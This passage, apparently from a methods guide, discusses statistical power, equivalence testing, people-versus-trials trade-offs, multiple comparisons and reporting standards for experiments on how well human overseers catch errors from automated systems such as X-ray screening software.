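Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested three groups of six students. The students searched X-ray images of metro passengers' bags with help from software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each student saw 100 images with a plain alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with a graded alarm, which added two less certain messages. The d′ analysis excluded a third format, which hid images the software judged safe.

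The published analysis implies that students' d′ with a given alarm had a standard deviation of about 0.56 within each group. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a difference in d′ between two levels of alarm reliability only if that difference was at least about 1.0. For an overseer with a false-positive rate of 5%, an increase of that size would mean catching 94% of hazards instead of 70%. Few changes to a display or a training course are likely to have so large an effect.

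Comparisons between the two alarms were more sensitive because each student used both. At 90% reliability, students' d′ was about 1.0 higher with the plain alarm than with the graded one (95% interval roughly 0.4 to 1.6). Their d′ with the graded alarm was 1.87, lower than the software's 2.56 on its own. This is some evidence that the graded alarm did harm at 90% reliability, but it comes from six students.

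### Exaggerated effects and missing ones

Significant results from small studies tend to overstate the effect. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* points out that an underpowered study usually misses a true effect, and finds it only when the sample happens to exaggerate it. With six people per group, an observed difference has to reach 1.29 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by a factor of at least 2.6. Editors and readers pay more attention to significant results, so the published record can be badly wrong even if every researcher reports honestly.

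The gap between 50% and 9% in the coding study is a likely example. Even if task order did matter, a repeat with more people would probably show a smaller difference.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two conditions are equal. Zhou found no significant overall effect of the software's reliability (p = 0.177), but a study with six people per group could easily have missed a substantial effect. Zhou also recommends the graded alarm for less reliable software, although the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability. That recommendation rests mainly on interviews and on trust ratings that also did not differ significantly.

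To argue that two conditions are practically equal, an evaluator has to decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval for the estimated difference lies within it. Zloteanu and Vuorre use ±0.1 in d′ as an illustration, but stress that the range needs to be chosen thoughtfully. Showing equality takes many people, since a study needs at least 32 per group to rule out differences of half a standard deviation either way, even if the observed difference is exactly zero.

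*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* handles null results well. With 60 people per condition, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 3.7 percentage points or an interaction of 5.9 points. The paper treats results below those sizes as "magnitude bounds, not evidence of absence".

### More people or more trials

Baker and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.15 between people (σ_b) and 0.47 within a person (σ_w) for a gambling task in which 504 people made 100 choices each. These values give a ρ of 0.09. The table shows how precisely a study could estimate overseers' average true-positive rate from 400 responses to hazards if overseers vary to a similar degree.

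| People | Hazards per person | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 4.6 | 87 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.8 | 218 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.3 | 313 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 2.5 |

For a fixed total number of hazards, testing more people with fewer hazards each always gives a more precise estimate, though the gains get smaller as people are added. *How Many Participants?* found much the same for reaction times by drawing virtual experiments from a data set of over 400 people. Power rose steeply between about 10 and 30 people, even though each person contributed fewer trials.

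But the total is seldom fixed, because people take time to recruit and train. Baker and colleagues found that raising the number of gambling choices from 5 to 40 per person halved the number of people needed, from 400 to 200. If recruiting and training one person costs as much as running *r* cases, the most economical number of cases per person is:

*k* = (σ_w/σ_b) × √*r*

With the figures above and an *r* of 40, the formula gives about 20. It ignores practice and fatigue, and planted faults become less surprising with repetition, so a study of rare hazards may have to use far fewer.

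The number of different cases also matters. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 items. That figure doesn't transfer directly to yes-or-no decisions, but it suggests that 71 silent defects is a small number.

Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend studies with few people and many trials each. They argue that each participant is a separate replication of the experiment, so a consistent result in six people counts as six successful replications. Vision researchers have long worked this way, often with two or three experienced observers, and Smith and Little see no sign of a replication crisis in that field.

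A group's average can misrepresent every member of the group. If people each learn a task suddenly but at different times, the group's average performance rises smoothly. Similarly, if overseers each stop checking abruptly but at different times, the average could look like a gradual decline in attention.

The defence works best for stable abilities that researchers can measure precisely, and it doesn't help much in establishing how common an effect is. If all six participants show an effect, the share of people who would show it could still be as low as about 61%. The defence also doesn't apply to a small study that reports only group averages. Each of Zhou's students saw about 30 threats and 70 harmless bags with each alarm, enough to estimate an individual d′ of 2 with a standard error of about 0.33. Publishing the six individual differences at 90% reliability would have shown whether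 the graded alarm hurt all six students or only one or two.

### Many comparisons in one study

If a study makes 20 independent comparisons and there are no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Zhou ran 15 tests of trust ratings and found one significant result (p = 0.025). With that many tests, at least one significant result would occur by chance about half the time. Zhou calls the other differences descriptive, but still concludes that trust followed the same pattern as performance.

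Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, the remedy for testing many overseers, works here too. The coding study compared 21 keyboard and cursor measures, which lowers the threshold to 0.24% (p = 0.0024). One result that passes is that participants spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 43% in tasks where they didn't (p < 0.001). The result about visible failures (p = 0.046) would not pass even if the researchers had made only two comparisons. However, they say they expected the strongest effect in the task right after a failure, so the split was not purely an afterthought.

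Correcting for multiple comparisons is less important for a single comparison that researchers named in advance, which is the main statistical reason to register a plan before collecting data. An exploratory result can still be worth reporting as an idea to test in the next study.

### What a report should state

- How many people, different tasks and decisions each group contributed, and why anyone was left out. Zhou recruited 21 students, explains one exclusion and analysed 18.
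- All four outcome counts for each person and condition, including interventions in sound cases.
- The results for each task, and the order in which people met the tasks.
- How the analysis allowed for repeated decisions by the same person and repeated use of the same task.
- The size of each difference with an interval, in plain rates as well as in d′ and the criterion.
- The smallest difference that would matter in practice, and the chance that the study would have detected it.
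- Every comparison the researchers made, and which of them they had planned.
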